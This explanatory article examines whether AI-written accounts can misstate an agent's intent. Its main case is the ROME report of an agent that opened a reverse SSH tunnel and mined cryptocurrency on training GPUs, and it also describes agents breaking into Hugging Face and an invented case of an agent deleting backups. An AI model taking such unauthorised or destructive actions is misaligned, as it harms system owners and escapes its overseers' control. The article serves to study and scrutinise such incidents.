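# Can AI-written accounts of an AI system mislead about its intent?

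## What a language model does when it writes about an agent

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and many can now also edit files, run commands and search the web. An agent here is a language model run in a loop by another program, which carries out the actions the model specifies and feeds back the results. Much of what people read about an agent's conduct also comes from a language model. The agent writes a message when it finishes and answers if someone asks for its reasons. Another model may summarise its logs or draft the incident report. These texts often state why the agent acted. To judge how reliable such a statement is, a reader needs to know how models produce text, and from what material.

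### Predicting the next token

A language model is trained on a very large collection of documents. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Language models write poems, code and incident reports this way.

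Predicting human writing well requires some grasp of human motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A model that learns to do this also learns to give reasons for what people do, because human accounts of actions usually include them.

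### Where the "I" comes from

After this first stage, the model has no consistent voice and will continue a speech just as readily as a forum argument or a manual. Developers then post-train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing replies they judge helpful and accurate and discouraging others. This produces a consistent speaker who says "I". Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, though they are unsure how fully this describes the system.

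Measurements from inside models fit the picture reasonably well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The largest single difference between roles ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the models' default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' extreme. For the one model whose pre-trained version was also public, nearly the same pattern appeared in that version, so the space of characters was there before post-training picked a spot in it. The hold on that spot is loose. When the experimenters pushed the internal activity away from the Assistant end, the models became more likely to identify as someone or something else. Conversations that pressed a model to reflect on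 its own processes also caused drift, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn an agent's reasons by asking. (A single question about a deleted file may of course have no such effect.)

Like other characters, the Assistant can talk about things that do not exist, and Marks and colleagues collect examples of it doing so. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro, and also described making mistakes when copying numbers off the screen. A Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

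In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, a half-sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", then reasoned about how to keep the goal hidden. They find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. The half-sentence presupposed a secret goal, so the most fitting continuation was to name one, and paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover.

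First-person text from a model can carry information. If the same internal representation of the Assistant shapes both what the model writes and what it does, a stated preference can predict conduct. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing Pokémon, sometimes wrote in a tone of panic, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse at those moments. The panicky sentences were useful to an observer whether or not anything in the system resembled panic. Some models may also have a limited ability to report on their own internal states. But fluency doesn't show that an account is accurate, because the process that produces an accurate "I did this because" also produces false claims like the one about the blazer and tie.

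### The agent loop

A model on its own can only emit text. What turns it into an agent is the surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put it as an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
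2. The model continues this prompt. Its output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. That message ends the turn.

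Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It ends with one line: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models shows the raw text behind such a session. The model generates its reasoning, tool requests and final answer through the same token-by-token process. Special markers sort this text into channels, which the harness uses to determine what to execute and what to show the user. Only the tool's result comes from outside the model. In the example of the failing tests, a reader would check the closing line against the test program's output.

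### What the loop leaves behind

A run and its aftermath can leave five kinds of record that bear on what the agent did.

| Record | Who writes it | When | From what input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The harness | As each call runs | The command the model requested and the result the computer returned |
| Reasoning trace | The agent's model | Before an action or an answer | The prompt so far |
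| Work report | The agent's model | Usually at the end of the task | The prompt as it stands by then, including tool results |
| After-the-fact explanation | Usually the same model, run again | When someone asks why | Whatever remains of the conversation, plus the question |
| Third-party write-up | A person, another model, or both | Any time afterwards | Whatever logs, reports and earlier accounts the writer has |

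The transcript is the full record of a run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and messages. Some harnesses routinely save most of it. For example, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes an agent's plans and reports, which are narration, from the log, which the harness records and the agent does not compose. However, the model does write the text of each command, so a comment inside a command or the description attached to a code change is model prose, even though it appears in the log. The model does not write the record that the command ran or the output that came back.

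The table's input column doesn't show most of the problem, which is that the input may itself be a summary or report. A model can process only so much text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older text with a summary. This is called compaction, and any work report the model writes afterward is based partly on that summary. An agent can also hand part of a job to a second agent, or subagent. Anthropic documents that the main agent receives only the subagent's final response, not its working, so the main agent's closing message about that part of the job is based on the subagent's own report.

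A reasoning trace may also be another model's paraphrase, even if it reads like the agent thinking aloud. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that users never receive Claude's raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and on recent Claude models even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it.

A model may have the least information to draw on when it explains its actions afterwards. OpenAI advises developers who run gpt-oss to keep the reasoning in the prompt while the model is still calling tools, and to drop it after the final answer. If the user then asks "why did you do that?", the model answers without the reasoning it wrote at the time. Other systems pass the earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, so what the model can draw on varies by product.

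### Actions, outcomes and motives

Suppose a user tells an agent that a disk is almost full and asks it to bring usage below 80 per cent. The case is invented. The agent makes six tool calls, and the harness logs them:

| Line | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `df -h /data` | 500 GB in total, 480 GB used (96%) |
| 2 | `du -sh /data/*` | backup 210 GB, media 115 GB, cache 95 GB, logs 60 GB |
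| 3 | `ls -lt /data/backup` | 14 files, the newest 41 days old |
| 4 | `rm -rf /data/backup` | completed without error |
| 5 | `ls /data` | cache, logs, media |
| 6 | `df -h /data` | 500 GB in total, 270 GB used (54%) |

The agent measured the disk, listed the folders by size, looked inside the backup folder, deleted it and measured again.

"The agent deleted the backup folder" is an action claim, and line 4 confirms it. "Disk usage fell from 96 to 54 per cent" is an outcome claim, and lines 1 and 6 confirm it. Some outcome claims can't be confirmed from the log alone. To confirm that "nothing of value was lost", someone would have to check what was in the folder and whether copies exist elsewhere.

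A motive claim says why. Here are three that an agent could write at the end of this run, or that a third party could write with "the agent" in place of "I":

- "I deleted the backup folder because it was the largest item, and removing it was the quickest way to free the space you needed."
- "I deleted the backup folder because its files were weeks out of date and I wanted to clear away material nobody was using."
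- "I deleted the backup folder so that nobody could restore the earlier versions of those files."

All three explanations fit every line of the log, and a model can write any of them with equal ease. Most readers would find the last one alarming and the other two dull. The user had asked for space, so the explanation from space is initially much more likely than the others. But emptying the cache alone would have brought usage down to 77 per cent, and a careful agent might have noticed that, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. The log contains evidence of this kind, but not enough to settle which explanation is right.

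Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the statements in thousands of real work reports using categories for what the agent did (about 12,800 statements), what it achieved (about 6,600) and what it refrained from doing (about 1,100). They had no category for the agent's reasons. That makes sense for a comparison with logs, because log entries bear on the other three but don't record reasons.

### What a claim about intent asserts

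Intent here means an internal state that steers a system towards an outcome, such that the system would act differently if the state were different. A system can have intent in this sense whether or not it is conscious. One log cannot establish intent, because it records only what the system did, not what it would have done if that state had been different.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intent. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not bother with the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying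 the car was an unintended side effect, even though he knew it would burn.

The test separates the three sentences about the backup folder. If emptying the cache were certain to free as much space as deleting the backups, an agent that only wanted space would be content to empty the cache. An agent that wanted to clear out old files or prevent a restoration would still delete the backups. If the newest backup were from last night, the agent clearing out old files would leave the folder alone, but the one trying to prevent a restoration would still delete it. An agent can also have several reasons at once, none of them sufficient alone, and Ward and colleagues cover that case by extending the definition to sets of outcomes.

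All three sentences leave out a further possibility, which is that the model may have learned in training to delete the biggest folder whenever a disk is full, without aiming at any outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the point with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical.

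An observer of animals starts with a fair idea of what they want. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets one infer the third, so a hungry dog's behaviour around food reveals something about what it believes. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and the observer has only the actions to work from. Observing varied runs helps, but the results are harder to interpret than they seem, because a change to the prompt may alter what the model treats as true, or the model may take it as a cue to play a role.

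Even unlimited runs would not be enough to determine an agent's goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour fits more than one combination of a goal and a method of pursuing it. Preferring the simplest combination does not solve the problem. For example, an agent that wants free disk space and plans well issues the same commands as one that wants a full disk and reliably picks the worst way to fill it. An observer would reject the second description, but only by assuming that the agent is roughly competent, which its behaviour alone does not establish. Knowing that the agent deleted the folder does not require this assumption, because line 4 is enough.

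## The ROME report and the disputed account of its cryptocurrency mining

Unlike the invented case of the deleted backup folder, a real case that drew wide attention in 2026 has no public log. Research groups affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had reported that an agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and that cryptocurrency was mined on their hardware. By March, many readers had heard that the agent did this to earn money for its task. The researchers had not given that reason, and a later statement attributed to them gave a different one.

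### What the paper reports

*Let It Flow* (2025), published jointly by the ROCK, ROLL, iFlow and DT groups, is mainly about software for training agents. The team used this software to train ROME, an agent for programming and similar work that builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The account of cryptocurrency mining takes up two paragraphs, about 350 words, in section 3.1.4, which covers data for teaching the agent to act safely.

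According to the team, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. Some alerts were for attempts to reach the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which is running heavy calculations to earn digital coins. The team suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times and in several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

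The team singles out two events. In one, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. SSH is a standard way of controlling one computer from another. Firewalls usually block unauthorized outside connections, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine makes the connection, and the outside machine can then use it to reach back in. The other event was cryptocurrency mining on graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training. The task prompts had asked for neither. The team concludes that both "emerged as instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

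The statements in these two paragraphs have very different support:

| Statement in the passage | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall flagged violations from the training servers | Record | Firewall alerts |
| Some of the traffic resembled mining | Record, with an interpretation | A match between the traffic and known patterns |
| The violations recurred across runs | Record | Alerts over time, without a count |
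| The traffic coincided with episodes of tool use | Comparison of two records | Timestamps from the firewall and the training system |
| The agent started the steps that led to the traffic | Summary of a record | Model logs, with no line quoted |
| The agent opened and used a reverse tunnel | Summary of a record | Presumably the same logs |
| Mining took place on the team's GPUs | Summary of a record | Not stated, and the sentence names no actor |
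| The prompts did not ask for tunnelling or mining | Summary of a record | Task prompts, with none quoted |
| The tasks did not require such behaviour | Judgement | The team's understanding of the tasks |
| An agent can produce such behaviour "spontaneously" during reinforcement learning | Inference | The observations above, with no comparison run |
| The events were "instrumental side effects" | Inference about the cause | No stated evidence |
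| "Quietly", "more troublingly", "most striking" | Rhetoric | The writer's choice of words |

The actions are fairly well supported. The firewall works independently of the model and of whoever wrote the paper, and the team began with its alerts and then traced them to the agent. Still, the agent could have started "the steps that led to" the traffic either by typing a mining command or by installing a software package for a programming task, with no sign that the package contained a miner. The team later built test scenarios with harmful dependencies planted in existing code, so it knew of this danger, but it doesn't mention ruling it out here. The tunnel is harder to explain this way, because the team writes that the agent both established and used it.

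The support for a motive is much weaker and rests on the phrase "instrumental side effects". In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one that a system pursues as a means to something else. Money is a common example because it helps with almost anything. A side effect is something the system didn't aim at, like the loss of Alice's car in Ward and colleagues' example. The phrase could therefore mean that the system mined to pay for something or that the mining was a by-product of clumsy tool use, and nothing else in the passage shows which the team meant.

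### How the story acquired a motive

The passage attracted little attention for two months. Then, in early March 2026, Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted a screenshot of it on X, with a comment that called the statements "insane" and noted how deep in a technical report they were. The technology site TechRound reported that the post had about 1.7 million views.

That month, a poster on an online forum about AI wrote that the model had mined cryptocurrency because it had "simply concluded that having liquid financial resources would aid it" in its task. A commenter asked whether the poster was inferring a motive that the paper doesn't mention. The poster pointed to the paper's use of the word "instrumental". Someone replied that the word was vague enough to fit other explanations, for instance that the model got distracted during a long task, invented a new goal and wanted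 the money for that. Another reader noted that the model might have mined for no further purpose.

News reports made the same leap. The Block, in *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), quoted the phrase about side effects and took it to mean that the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. According to The Cryptonomist's *Researchers uncover rogue alibaba ai behavior after experimental agent secretly mines crypto* (2026), the agent "appears to have concluded" much the same. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* said, without such a hedge, that the optimisation process "identified" computing power and money as useful. Semafor, in *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), did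 not describe the agent's reasoning but discussed the case alongside the theory that powerful AIs will seek real-world power whatever their mission.

Other writers suggested a different motive for the agent, which was to get a higher score. TechRound wrote that extra computing power and network access improved its reward. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also described mining as a way to get a high score, though its writer denied that ROME had made a conscious decision and acknowledged that the trigger was unclear. Section 3.1.4 gives no reward figures for the flagged episodes, so it provides no evidence for either article's explanation.

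It is also hard to see how either motive would work. For the programming tasks in this pipeline, success is determined by unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Mining coins would not help the agent pass those tests, and the team mentions nothing the agent could have bought with them. A model can act on a mistaken belief, but showing that this happened would require signs of the belief in the transcript.

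Retellings also exaggerated what the agent did. Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), wrote of a "side hustle" and a "hidden backdoor", although the team never states that the agent hid the tunnel. *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post by grith, a company with a security product to launch, adds that the agent got into cloud billing accounts, but Section 3.1.4 does not mention this. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, carries a roughly correct AI-generated summary titled *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). But the monitor's explanation for listing the case begins with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. The monitor probably took this from the Axios article, which mentions such a lawsuit further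 down, or from a similar story.

*StealthBench* (2026), a paper on how well hacking agents avoid detection, later repeated the motive. Its reference list includes the forum post with a note that the agent mined "to acquire financial resources for task completion". *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) instead cites section 3.1.4 itself, and its note mentions the tunnel and the mining without giving a reason.

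### Did a model write the passage?

There is also doubt about whether a person wrote the two paragraphs. An employee of Pangram Labs, which makes a detector for AI-written text, ran the paper through the detector and posted the result on X. According to forum readers who relayed the result, the detector classified most of the paper as human-written but the mining story as AI-written.

The organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) ran the same detector on submissions to their position paper track. They explain that it splits a document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags any window above 0.75. If the employee used similar settings, the whole mining story would fill one or two windows, so the result would rest on one or two of these estimates.

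Forum readers disagreed about how far to trust such a judgement. One called AI detectors notoriously unreliable. This reader argued that because developers train models to imitate human writing, people and models sometimes produce the same text, and no classifier can tell those cases apart. The reader then wrote a paragraph by hand, included the phrase "as an AI language model", and presented Pangram's output on it as a false alarm. Another reader replied that this view was out of date, that Pangram raises fewer false alarms than nearly all its competitors, and that a short text containing that phrase proves little. The forum uses Pangram to screen posts. The second reader had also thought the report's passage sounded AI-written before hearing of the test, but conceded that the forum has no independent way to count false alarms.

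The overlap argument shows only that no detector can be perfect. Neither it nor a trick paragraph gives an error rate. The comparison within the paper is better evidence than a single flag, because a detector that wrongly flags this team's English should have flagged other parts of the paper too. But the mining story is a dramatic narrative in the middle of a long technical description, and the change of genre might cause a detector to err. A model probably helped word the story, but one or two flagged windows can't make that certain.

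Even if a model wrote the account, that wouldn't make the story false. A researcher with a firewall report and a page of notes can ask a model for two polished paragraphs, which would then be as accurate as the notes. A detector scores the text without access to those notes. Such use of AI is common, and the NeurIPS organisers found substantial AI writing in 273 of 969 submissions, or 28 per cent. The team also had no obvious reason to make the story up. One forum reader argued that people who invent a sensational incident don't usually leave it in the middle of a technical report and say no more about it.

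AI drafting would matter for words such as "proactively", "quietly" and "instrumental", which a model could easily add to notes that contained only events. The forum post's author had defended the money motive by arguing that any researcher in this field knows what "instrumental" means, and that a paper with so many authors must have been proofread. This argument works only if a person chose the word or at least considered it. One participant asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an interpretation. Claude offered two readings, a by-product of tool use and a learned pursuit of useful resources, and suggested that the wording looked like a deliberate hedge. If a model had written the phrase, Claude would have been inferring human authors' intentions from another model's choice of words.

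### The security-audit explanation

Also in March, an X account called FutureLab2025 posted an explanation, which a forum reader passed on as a follow-up from Alibaba, though that attribution is uncertain. According to the two sentences quoted on the forum, "we" had a model carry out a security audit to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, but the model "went off-script". To "construct a suspicious process scenario", it chose to "simulate" a program that mines cryptocurrency. When The Block published its article on 8 March, neither Alibaba nor the paper's lead author had responded to its request for comment.

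If the explanation is right, little evidence remains that the model was motivated by money. An audit of a strangely busy server assumes that something is keeping it busy, and a hidden miner is a typical cause. The model would have supplied that stock example, as Claude did with paperclips in Marks and colleagues' demonstration. A security audit is also a plausible task for this pipeline, since the team collected system-administration problems from developer forums.

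The explanation is compatible with the paper's claim that no prompt requested mining, since a prompt can ask for an audit without asking for a miner. But leaving out the audit would be a serious omission, because a reader who knew about it would find the mining much less surprising.

Several parts of the original report remain unexplained:

- The tunnel. Investigating a busy processor doesn't call for a connection to an outside address. One could suppose that the model was staging a complete break-in, with remote access for the imaginary attacker, but the quoted sentences don't mention this.
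- The recurrence. The firewall alerts came back across several runs, while the follow-up describes one task. The two may fit together, because the team ran several agent programs with different models on its tasks, and a single audit task could have set off the firewall repeatedly. Nobody has confirmed that it did.
- The hardware. The follow-up is about a server's processor use, and the paper is about GPUs diverted from training.
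- The traffic. A script that only keeps a processor busy produces no mining traffic, yet the firewall flagged some. Perhaps the model ran real mining software as its "simulation". In that case the word describes a purpose, and the firewall saw the real thing.

The follow-up is also a claim about motive. The quotation within it, about a suspicious process scenario, may come from the model's reasoning trace or a comment in its code, in which case it at least dates from the time of the action. It may equally come from a summary that a person or a model wrote afterwards.

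Sceptics also added details. One forum reader took the follow-up to mean that a teacher model had staged an attack for a student model to investigate, though neither a teacher nor a student appears in the quoted sentences. This reading is less alarming than the claim that the agent wanted money, but it also goes beyond the evidence.

### Which model acted

Most of the news reports blamed ROME by name, but the two paragraphs never name it. They refer to "the agent" and "a language-model agent", and the follow-up refers to "a model".

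The passage appears in the part of the paper about assembling data, before the part about training, which gives a reason to doubt that ROME was the misbehaving agent. It opens with the team "rolling out the instances for the trajectory". In the paper, an instance is a runnable task, and a trajectory is the record of an agent working on one. To collect trajectories, the team ran several agent programs, each with different language models. Elsewhere, the paper lists Claude and a much larger Qwen model among the "strong teacher models" that produced examples for ROME to learn from. The misbehaving agent may have been running one of these models. The team also writes that it used the resulting safety data in "subsequent post-training", which suggests that the incident came before at least some of ROME's reinforcement learning.

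However, the team says it checked the firewall's timestamps against "RL traces", and it places the behaviour "during iterative RL optimization". That makes the model sound like ROME or an early version of it. Both readings could be true if the team alternated between collecting data and training, as developers often do.

If the model was a teacher model that was only generating examples, the team's training wasn't changing it, and "under RL optimization" can't be the cause in the sense the paper suggests, but the tunnel and the mining would still have happened. Small factual errors of this kind are common in incident reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76, usually for a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more conflicted with their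 sources.

### Records that would settle it

Two coders gave each of the 16 entries in *Deviant Machines* (2026), a review of agent incidents made public between February and September 2026, one rating for confidence that the agent took the action and another for confidence in the stated reason. Confidence in the action was high for 13 entries, but confidence in the reason was high for only one. A high rating for the reason required a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. The ROME case is not among the 16, but it has neither, so no version of its motive could receive a high rating.

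Alibaba could answer most of the open questions from records that it probably had at the time:

- The tool-call log of the flagged episodes would contain the commands. They would reveal whether the miner was real, whose wallet it paid into, and where the tunnel led.
- The task prompts would confirm or refute the security audit.
- The name and version of the model in each episode would establish whether ROME acted, and whether it was in reinforcement learning at the time.
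- The full list of firewall alerts, matched to tasks, would separate one troublesome task from a general habit.
- The scores of the flagged episodes, next to other attempts at the same tasks, would test the claim that mining improved the reward.
- The files and packages that the agent loaded would expose a hidden miner or planted instructions.
- The reasoning traces would reveal whether the model wrote about money, about a scenario for an audit, or about neither before it acted.
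- The notes and drafts behind section 3.1.4 would show where the word "instrumental" came from.

An outsider without these records could still run an experiment. Wang and colleagues rebuild a reported incident offline in two versions that differ only in whether the suspected cause is present, and compare how often agents do the harm in each. They exclude research prototypes such as ROME, but someone could give ROME an audit of a busy server and a similar task with no hint of a suspicious process. If miners turned up only in the audit, the follow-up would be much more credible. ROME's developers have released the model for anyone to run, but they created safety data in response to this incident and meant to use it in later training, so the released model may refuse to do what the earlier one did.

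## How AI-written accounts of another system get its motives wrong

If a model worded the ROME passage, it may have added the word "instrumental" when nothing in the researchers' notes suggested it. That would be an ordinary drafting error, since models that turn notes or logs into prose sometimes add causes, drop qualifications or adopt their source's viewpoint. Any of these can add a motive that nobody had evidence for, or remove one that the evidence supported.

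### From notes to a finished report

An engineer investigating the agent that deleted the backup folder might write down four facts: the user wanted disk usage below 80 per cent, the agent deleted `/data/backup`, usage fell from 96 to 54 per cent, and the newest backup was 41 days old. The engineer might then paste these notes into a chatbot and ask for an incident report.

The model receives the request and the notes as one piece of text and continues it token by token. After "usage fell from 96 to", the notes make "54" by far the most likely continuation, so the model will probably copy the figure correctly. But it also draws on what it learned in training about incident reports, which typically have a summary, a timeline, a root cause, an assessment of the damage and some lessons.

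The notes don't give a root cause, but most incident reports state one under the heading "Root cause", so the model may write that "the agent prioritised speed over data safety". This guess reads like a finding. The model then continues from that sentence, so the lessons may well include a recommendation to make agents value data safety more. The finished report will be consistent, but only because several parts of it rest on the same guess. The model could instead write "root cause unknown", and a careful request makes that more likely.

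The best measurements of this kind of gap-filling come from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft notes of consultations and reviewers can compare the notes with what was said. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 per cent contained at least one error that two AI models tried and failed to refute. Some notes of telephone calls presented the patient's history as findings from a physical examination, which is impossible by telephone. Clinical notes usually have a section for examination findings, and the scribes apparently filled it with the information they had. The overall error rate depends heavily on the standard used, and between 28 and 97 per cent of sampled notes failed when Fox and colleagues varied it.

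In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted invented causes separately. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes against the transcripts and found 191 that the transcripts did not support, including 20 errors about causes. One note described a patient's chest pain as stress-related, though the reviewer couldn't see where the physician had said so.

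Models may invent causes more often when they describe tool-call logs than the medical rate of 20 sentences in 13,000 suggests. Physicians often state causes aloud during a consultation, so the model can copy them. A tool-call log contains no reasons, so a model asked for one has much more to fill in. Some of the medical prompts also included precautions, and one told the model not to supply causes that the physician had not specified.

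Shorter source material may increase the risk. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the model reduce each transcript to a list of concise facts and then write the note from the list. Across 25 notes, this produced 25 serious unsupported statements, compared with 4 when a model wrote directly from the transcripts. A list of facts omits much of what connected them, and the model may have guessed at the connections, though the two set-ups could have differed in other ways. A revised prompt, which among other changes let the model write "unknown" where information was missing, reduced the serious errors from 4 to 1. The numbers are small, but giving a model an acceptable way to leave a gap seems to help.

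### Words that add a motive

Unsupported claims about motive enter an account most easily through its verbs. The harness recorded that the command `rm -rf /data/backup` completed without error. "The agent deleted the folder" adds nothing to that record, but "decided to delete" implies that the agent considered alternatives, and "resorted to deleting" implies that it had run out of them.

"Attempted" is harder to judge. Engineers normally use it for a command that failed, so "attempted to connect" may mean only that the connection didn't go through. But the word can also imply purpose. If the log shows only one blocked connection, "attempted to bypass the firewall" attributes an aim to the agent that the log doesn't establish.

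Connecting words can also suggest a motive. "The disk was 96 per cent full. The agent deleted the backup folder" contains two facts. Joining them with "so" or "because" adds a reason, and even "to" can add one, as in "deleted the backup folder to free space". Smooth prose needs connections like these, so an AI told to turn bullet points into paragraphs is partly being told to add them.

A cautious engineer might have written that the agent "may have" chosen the backups because they took up the most space. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models preserve such qualifications. They used software to mark 9,184 qualifying phrases, such as "possible" before "pneumonia", in 1,200 medical documents, and had three models either summarise the documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Of the findings that appeared in the new text, the models stated 38 to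 45 per cent outright, without the qualifying phrase. They made only about 1 to 2 per cent less certain.

Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertainty lowered the rate of flat assertions to between 24 and 40 per cent, depending on the model and the task. When Du and colleagues asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify such phrases by degree of certainty, it was right 78 per cent of the time. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because about a third of the marked phrases were plain denials such as "no evidence of", and a hand check found that the software had marked only 82 per cent of phrases correctly. Still, the errors lean so heavily towards certainty that faulty marking is unlikely to explain them all. The same change in an incident report would present a possible motive as an established one.

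Summaries can also widen a claim's scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their scientific source texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity, changed a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, while the Claude models did so in at most 20 per cent. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely.

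All ten models are now old, and nobody has repeated the test on incident reports. The change of tense would matter there because it turns an event ("the agent opened a tunnel during one task") into a tendency ("the agent opens tunnels during tasks"), which readers can easily take as a sign of what the agent wants.

### The request and the viewpoint

Models are very sensitive to what a request appears to call for, so even small differences in wording can matter. The question "Why did the agent delete the backups?" presupposes that the agent had a reason, while "What does the log establish about the deletion?" does not.

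Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In each, two things were correlated but the data could not establish that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal judgement in 92 to 100 per cent of trials when the request was framed as an academic question, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when it was framed as a request for practical advice about the same data. Only one of 200 responses to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale remained cautious.

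Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and they were cautious again in 71 to 100 per cent of cases. So the models could identify the problem, but hadn't mentioned it when asked for advice. A manager who asks for an incident report with lessons for next time is also asking for something practical, and may get a report that states a cause confidently for the same reason.

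Two studies deal directly with motives, though the motives are people's. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 questions about ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open, by a strict count that excludes any answer whose advice presupposed a particular interpretation. By a looser standard, 29 answers settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. One researcher classified all the answers, and the models date from early 2025.

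Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, got much more tentative answers at first. Their eight models expressed high certainty in fewer than 5 per cent of their initial explanations for 604 ambiguous episodes. Much of the difference is probably due to the first request, which asked for as many plausible explanations as possible. The scripted user then asked three more times what explained the behaviour, and finally pleaded for a clear answer. The models became more certain, although the user had added no facts about the episode. They were also more certain than when given the final question without the earlier exchange, so its wording alone does not explain the change.

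Something similar could happen during editing. An investigator who finds a draft too vague may ask repeatedly what the agent was trying to do. If a later draft is more definite, the investigator should check whether it draws on new evidence.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the narrator. When the person involved told the story, the models developed that person's interpretation in 36 per cent of answers, compared with 19 per cent when the question described a comparable situation from outside. This matters for transcripts because much of a transcript is the agent's own account, including its reasoning, its messages and its descriptions of its changes. The transcript may contain nothing from the people whose files or systems were affected, so a model that summarises it relies mainly on the agent's version of events.

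### METR's analysis agents

The best direct evidence about AI-written accounts of other AI systems comes from an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used AI in the investigation and what the AI got wrong.

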